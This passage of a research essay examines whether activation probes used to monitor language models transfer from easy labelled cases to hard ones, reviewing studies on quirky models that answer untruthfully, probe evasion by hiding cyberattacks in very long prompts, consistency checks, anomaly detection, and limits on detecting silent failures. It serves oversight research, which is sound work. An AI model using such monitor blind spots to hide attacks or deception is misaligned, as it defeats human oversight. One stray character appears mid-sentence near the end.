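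A proper test would have to distinguish patches that transfer a method for judging statements from patches that transfer only an answer. Poulis and colleagues, for example, used statements saying that exactly two of the listed cities are in France. The state at the end of a statement with two cities may contain the verdict on those two cities, which doesn't help with a list of five. A patch that copied that verdict would still look successful whenever the two statements had the same truth value. Each long statement should therefore receive states from both true and false short ones. The short statements would have supplied something of general use only if the model's verdicts on the long ones improved in both cases.

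The experimenters would also have to choose the layer, position and source statement without looking at the hard answers, for example by first patching from two cities to three. They would then make one patch per hard question and count both the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils. Qian and Scherrer's controls would help show how much of any improvement comes from the patched state's content. A state from a successful run on the same hard question would set the upper limit, while states from unrelated questions and an average state would show how much comes from a general signal. Random vectors of equal length would show the effect of disturbance alone. Patching should also beat asking the model to reason in writing, since a patch may achieve no more than that.

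A negative result would be harder to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses matched arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit carries over to the next column. Patching a short span of states from one problem into the other should change the next digit of the answer. In two versions of a model, it changed the odds of the expected digit by less than 2%, and in the wrong direction. The model may represent the carry across more tokens or layers than the patch covered, so a patch from an easy question could fail even if the hard question uses the same computation.

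## Choosing training examples and checking a probe without correct answers

An overseer without correct answers to the hard questions can still choose carefully which labelled cases to train a probe on, and can run tests that don't require those answers. The fourth premise of the argument for reuse is that such tests will reveal a failure.

### Covering the kinds of case

Developers rarely have enough labelled conversations of the kind a probe should detect, so they usually ask a language model to write some. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how many of these synthetic examples a probe needs for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction.

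Each property covers several kinds of conversation. The high-stakes set has four, including clinical documents and dialogues between doctors and patients. The instruction set has six, each with a different failure, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, or repeating the answer to an earlier question. For each property, four language models each wrote up to 590 training conversations. Checkervarty tested the probes mainly with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, on conversations built from existing datasets.

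The probes needed few examples when the training and test conversations were of the same kind. The median number needed for half of the eventual improvement was about 7 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 11 for instruction following. When real conversations replaced generated ones, the numbers were 12, 9 and 17, respectively. When the training set mixed all the kinds, half of the improvement took about 8 examples for high-stakes situations, 18 for harmful replies and 117 for instruction following.

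The difference comes mostly from how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation works on another. To measure this, Checkervarty left one kind out of the training set, tested the probe on that kind, and compared the improvement with that from training on the full set. Here is the calculation with invented numbers.

| Kind left out | Improvement in AUROC with all kinds | Improvement without this kind | Share kept |
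|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 0.30 | 0.12 | 40% |
| Contradicting a document | 0.30 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Repeating an earlier answer | 0.20 | 0.18 | 90% |

In this example, a probe trained on the other kinds learns almost everything it needs to detect repeated answers, but less than half of what it needs to detect refusals. The test is useful to an overseer because each left-out kind stands in for one she has not thought of. Checkervarty also trained probes on a single kind and tested them on the others. The actual medians for both tests were as follows.

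| Property | Share kept, generated | Share kept, real | AUROC on other kinds, generated | AUROC on other kinds, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 95% | 95% | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 90% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 67% | 51% | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The order is the same throughout, but transfer is clearly worse on real conversations. An AUROC of 0.80 for instruction following looks usable, while 0.59 is not far above guessing. Testing only on generated conversations would therefore overestimate transfer. Even the figures for generated data benefited somewhat from real labels, because Checkervarty used a small labelled set from the same sources as the test conversations to decide when to stop training.

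Checkervarty turns transfer into a rule for how many more examples a mixed set needs than a single kind does:

multiplier = 1 + 2 × (number of kinds − 1) × (1 − transfer AUROC)

For instruction following on real data, the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured median was 4.7. The rule was within a factor of two for 12 of 14 kinds on real data, but for only 8 of 13 on generated data. Comparing the directions for different kinds would not have worked as a substitute, because the directions were about equally close to perpendicular under all three properties.

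Listing the kinds for the model that writes the examples can help a probe more than asking for more examples. When the prompt gave only a definition of instruction following and one example, probes trained on 590 conversations had an average AUROC of 0.71. When the prompt described the six kinds, the average was 0.84. With one of the models, adding more conversations written from the first prompt lowered the AUROC from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590. For harmful replies, listing the kinds made almost no difference. Checkervarty didn't test truth, so an overseer would have to run the leave-one-out test on her own labelled cases to find out which of these patterns holds for truth.

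### Changes that the training set did not include

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a change in the length of prompts rather than their subject matter. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. They trained mostly on short prompts because including very long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then hid attacks in prompts that were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

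| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighted average) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 highest scores, one per component | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

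The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a long prompt dilutes an attack. Suppose the 20 tokens of an attack score 10 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (200 − 20)/40 = 4.5, and the probe flags the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.9998, so the probe misses the attack. Moving the threshold would hardly help, since a harmless prompt scores −1 and ordinary variation between prompts would be much larger than the difference. Using only the highest scores avoids dilution, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few will probably score high by accident.

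All five probes performed similarly on short attacks. The researchers set the thresholds using only short prompts, so that step could not have shown that two of the probes would miss most long attacks. The probe with a ten-token window solved this problem without any long training prompts, but it missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, and no probe was best under every kind of change.

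McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on roughly 8,000 generated conversations in four languages, deliberately varying their length, tone and style. Probes trained on one variation, such as one language or one tone, worked about as well on the others. On six outside datasets, the best probes for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had an average AUROC above 0.91. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones.

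One of the six datasets contains statements about mental health, and McKenzie and colleagues did not use it during development. On this dataset, the probes did worse than almost all the language models they were meant to replace, and their probabilities were badly calibrated. The researchers say they do not know why. The probes had passed tests for language, length, tone and style, but those tests did not reveal this weakness because they covered only the differences the researchers had thought to include. Checkervarty's tests of the high-stakes property reuse four of the six datasets but not this one, so their high transfer figures don't cover the case where an earlier probe is known to have failed.

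Handwritten examples showed that single words could still make the probes misclassify text. One probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but changed its classification when the researchers deleted "emergency". This happened even though they had filtered the training data to remove examples dominated by such words. The probes had learned more than vocabulary, since a classifier that used only word statistics did much worse overall.

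### Holding out the hardest labelled cases

An overseer can simulate the jump to hard cases by training a probe only on the easiest cases she can label and testing it on the hardest ones she can label. Suppose she sorts questions into six levels of difficulty and can label only the easiest four. A probe trained on level 1 has an AUROC of 0.97 on level 2, 0.93 on level 3 and 0.89 on level 4. If the AUROC keeps falling by 0.04 per level, it will be 0.85 on level 5 and 0.81 on level 6.

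A sharp fall between levels 2 and 4 would be a good reason to abandon the probe. A gentle decline is less informative, because the benefit of easy examples can disappear on the hardest cases, as it did with chess puzzles. The overseer also has to place the unlabelled questions on the same scale, but common measures of difficulty barely agree with one another.

A probe's success on harder questions may also be a poor guide to how it handles other changes. In Mallen and colleagues' experiments, difference in means transferred better than the usual linear classifiers from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones, but it had no such advantage from Alice's questions to Bob's. If the overseer picked a probe by its results on harder truthful cases, she might pick the wrong one for untruthful cases.

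More seriously, a probe that tracks what people believe would pass, as it would on any case she can label correctly. Mallen and colleagues relate their work to sandwiching, an approach that partly avoids this problem. Non-experts, or people working under artificial handicaps, label the data used to build the tool, and experts who know more than the model grade the result. The test can then include questions that would have fooled the people who built the tool.

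Problems whose answers a program can check separate truth from human belief, even where no expert could do so unaided. For example, a proof may convince every available mathematician and still contain a step that Lean rejects. An overseer should include as many of these problems as she can. However, they come mostly from mathematics and programming, and whether a probe tested on them transfers to fuzzy research questions is a separate question.

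### Comparing versions of the same claim

If a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Beijing is in China" and 0.8 to "Beijing is not in China", at least one of those probabilities is wrong, and we can tell without knowing where Beijing is. This test would expose a probe that tracks the close association between the two names. It would also have exposed the early-layer probes that ranked negated statements about cities almost perfectly backwards.

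Paraphrases work in the same way, since rewording a claim shouldn't change whether it is true. Mallen and colleagues list this as a property that a representation of truth should have. They also fine-tuned and probed a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with at least ten different wordings of the prompt. On Bob's hard questions, the average performance gap recovered over nine combinations of probing method and training data fell from 63% to 41%. Contrast-consistent search trained on the easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Across the models they tested, varied wording did not make the models' own answers significantly worse, so the problem was mainly in what the probes could extract.

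When the overseer checks a probe on translated claims, she should compare how it ranks them as well as its verdicts. If only the verdicts differ, the probe may just need a new threshold. She also needs someone to confirm that the translations preserve the meaning, since a difference would produce a false alarm.

Disagreement between versions is good evidence of a fault somewhere, but agreement is much weaker evidence that a probe tracks truth, because people's beliefs and many other properties can be just as consistent. Farquhar and his colleagues raised this objection to contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe to pass this kind of test.

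### Comparing probes

An overseer can also train several probes and look for hard cases on which they disagree. If five probes each made mistakes independently on 20% of cases, all five would be wrong on only about 0.03% of cases (0.2⁵). But if they had all learned the same wrong property, they would all be wrong on the same 20%.

Comparing probes that differ only in their random starting weights can still reveal errors. When Farquhar and his colleagues tested contrast-consistent search with a character who misclassified texts about companies, almost half of the probes copied that mistake. The disagreement between probes would have shown, without any labels, that something was wrong with the company classifications, but not which probes were right.

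In other cases, such a comparison reveals nothing. Jayabahu fitted probes on truthful answers in three separately trained models, and all the probes ranked the truth almost perfectly backwards when the models lied, so any agreement between them would have been on the wrong answer. A majority vote among probes, which Canavan and colleagues tried with mixed success, can't remove mistakes that most of the probes share.

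The comparison is more useful when the judges have different sources of error. McKenzie and colleagues averaged the scores of their probe and a small fine-tuned language model on the conversations where the probe was least certain. The combination did better than either alone, even though the language model was the weaker of the two, so their mistakes must have differed. However, GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations. Human annotators largely agreed with its labels, but if GPT-4o systematically mislabelled which conversations were high-stakes, the probe and the language model could both learn the same errors, and the test would count those errors as correct.

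### Measuring distance from the source cases

Another approach is to leave the probe's verdict aside and ask whether a new case resembles the cases on which it worked. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of numbers for the new case, μ is the average list for the source cases, and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the numbers vary independently, the formula divides each squared difference from the average by that number's variance, adds the results and takes the square root. Suppose the average is (0, 0) and the variances are 100 and 1. The cases (10, 0) and (0, 10) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(100/100) = 1 and √(100/1) = 10, so the first is quite ordinary and the second is very unusual. This distance can be calculated without target labels, unlike the Mahalanobis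 cosine similarity between a source probe and a target probe.

Mallen and colleagues used it to detect when a quirky model was answering in Bob's untruthful way. They fitted a probe at every layer and represented each question as the list of the probes' scores. They calculated μ and Σ from Alice's easy questions alone, so the detector had no examples of Bob. Averaged over the supervised probing methods, its AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions was about 0.94. It was nearly perfect on almost all the datasets where the model answered very differently for the two names. A likely reason is that the scores from the middle and late layers agree when the model is truthful and differ when it is about to give an answer it has computed to be wrong.

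AUROC measures how well the detector ranks cases, but an overseer also needs a threshold. Suppose Alice's easy questions lie at distances from 1 to 3, her hard ones from 5 to 7, and Bob's hard ones from 8 to 10. The AUROC for separating the two sets of hard questions is 1. But an overseer who has seen only the easy questions might reasonably set the threshold at 4, which would flag every hard question, including those the model answers truthfully. She could instead inspect the most distant 5% of cases, but she would then inspect some even when nothing was wrong, and she might miss most of the untruthful answers if there were many.

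Later results are less encouraging. With their wider set of names, Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for every model and task. Even on sentiment and city populations, where Llama 3.1 8B had learned to answer differently for names like Bob, the average AUROC was below 0.8. Trying several detectors helped little, since they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Scores from Mahalanobis distance and another standard measure of unusualness had a correlation of 0.97.

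A large distance doesn't show that a probe is wrong, either. The number-comparison probe detected malicious commands fairly well in the larger Llama model, even though sequences of computer commands are nothing like comparisons of two numbers. A small distance can also be falsely reassuring. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that uses the same mechanism on every question. That mechanism never tracks truth but happens to give true answers wherever people can check, so the model could go wrong on a hard question without doing anything unusual.

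### Scores on source cases as a forecast

The easiest check is to score the probe on labelled source cases that it did not train on. Mallen and colleagues compared this score with the AUROC on Bob's hard questions for probes from every layer and model. The source score predicted transfer well for two methods that train without labels, contrast-consistent search and a method based on principal components, but much less reliably for supervised probes.

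A supervised probe can score well on Alice's easy questions by tracking the answer the model is about to give instead of the truth. The label-free probes rarely followed the model's untruthful output, so a good score on Alice's easy questions usually meant that they also worked for Bob.

This predictability comes with lower performance. When trained on the easy questions, both label-free methods recovered an average of 54% of the performance gap, compared with 75% for the best supervised method. Training them on all the questions, including the unlabelled hard ones, lowered this to 15% for contrast-consistent search and 36% for the other method. Mallen and colleagues hope for a supervised method that, like the label-free probes, tends to ignore the model's output.

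The forecast may also hold only for this kind of change. In these experiments, the main alternative to truth was Bob's answer. If the hard cases contain a more salient alternative, such as political leaning, a high score on easy cases does not guarantee that a probe will do well on the hard ones. The probe's confidence on the hard cases is no better guide, since most methods are as confident about value judgements as about mathematics.

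### Why a failure can stay silent

Each of these tests can catch some bad probes, but even all of them together can't catch every one. The familiarity example shows why. The table shows the results of applying that example's probe, with direction (2, 6), in two possible worlds where the model's internal states are identical, much like the two worlds Li and Cai constructed.

| Case | State | Probe's verdict | First world | Second world |
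|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy claim A | (1, 3) | true | true | true |
| Easy claim B | (−1, −3) | false | false | false |
| Hard claim C | (1, −1) | false | true | false |
| Hard claim D | (−1, 1) | true | false | true |

The probe gets both hard claims wrong in the first world, where the first number represents truth, and both right in the second, where the second number does. The overseer observes the same states, easy labels and probe scores in both worlds. If the paraphrases, the other probes and the distances are also the same, every test gives the same result in both worlds, so whatever she concludes about the probe will be wrong in one of them.

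*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. Without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy on target cases can be determined only if the source data, the unlabelled target cases and the assumptions about how the two differ leave just one possible relation between target cases and their labels. So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of change. Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, for a related problem, that a larger sample describes the cases more accurately but doesn't show which possible labelling is correct.

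Both results allow for success under suitable assumptions. For example, an overseer can estimate accuracy without labels for the hard cases if only the proportion of true claims changes, and true and false claims each look the same as before. But assuming that truth looks the same on hard cases means assuming the second premise of the argument for reuse. The fourth premise therefore can't fully make up for doubts about the others, because the tests meant to reveal a failure depend on similar assumptions.

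Canavan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, an inadequate method may appear to work until it fails catastrophically. Their example is a tool for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They recommend testing methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties expected in use, such as a prominent feature that a probe could detect instead of truth. This is sensible, but they note that the real task may have a difficulty nobody anticipated.

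The best remedy is to get at least a few labels for the hard cases. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the target datasets improved their probes. Labels can also be used to audit a probe. Suppose an overseer pays experts to label 50 hard cases, and the probe is right on all of them. If its true error rate were 6%, the chance of getting all 50 right would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%, so the true rate is probably below 6%.

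She has to choose the 50 cases at random for this calculation to work. If she sent the experts only the cases on which the probe is uncertain, they would never see the ones it gets wrong with confidence. For example, a probe that averages over 900,000 tokens may give a hidden attack the same low score as a harmless prompt. A random sample would eventually include some of these cases.隐Selecting uncertain cases can still be an efficient way to correct individual verdicts. Kramár and colleagues lowered their error rate by passing about 8% of prompts, those with intermediate scores, to a language model. The random sample also has to include the questions that the experts find hardest. If they cannot answer those even after weeks of work, the audit covers only the questions they can answer.
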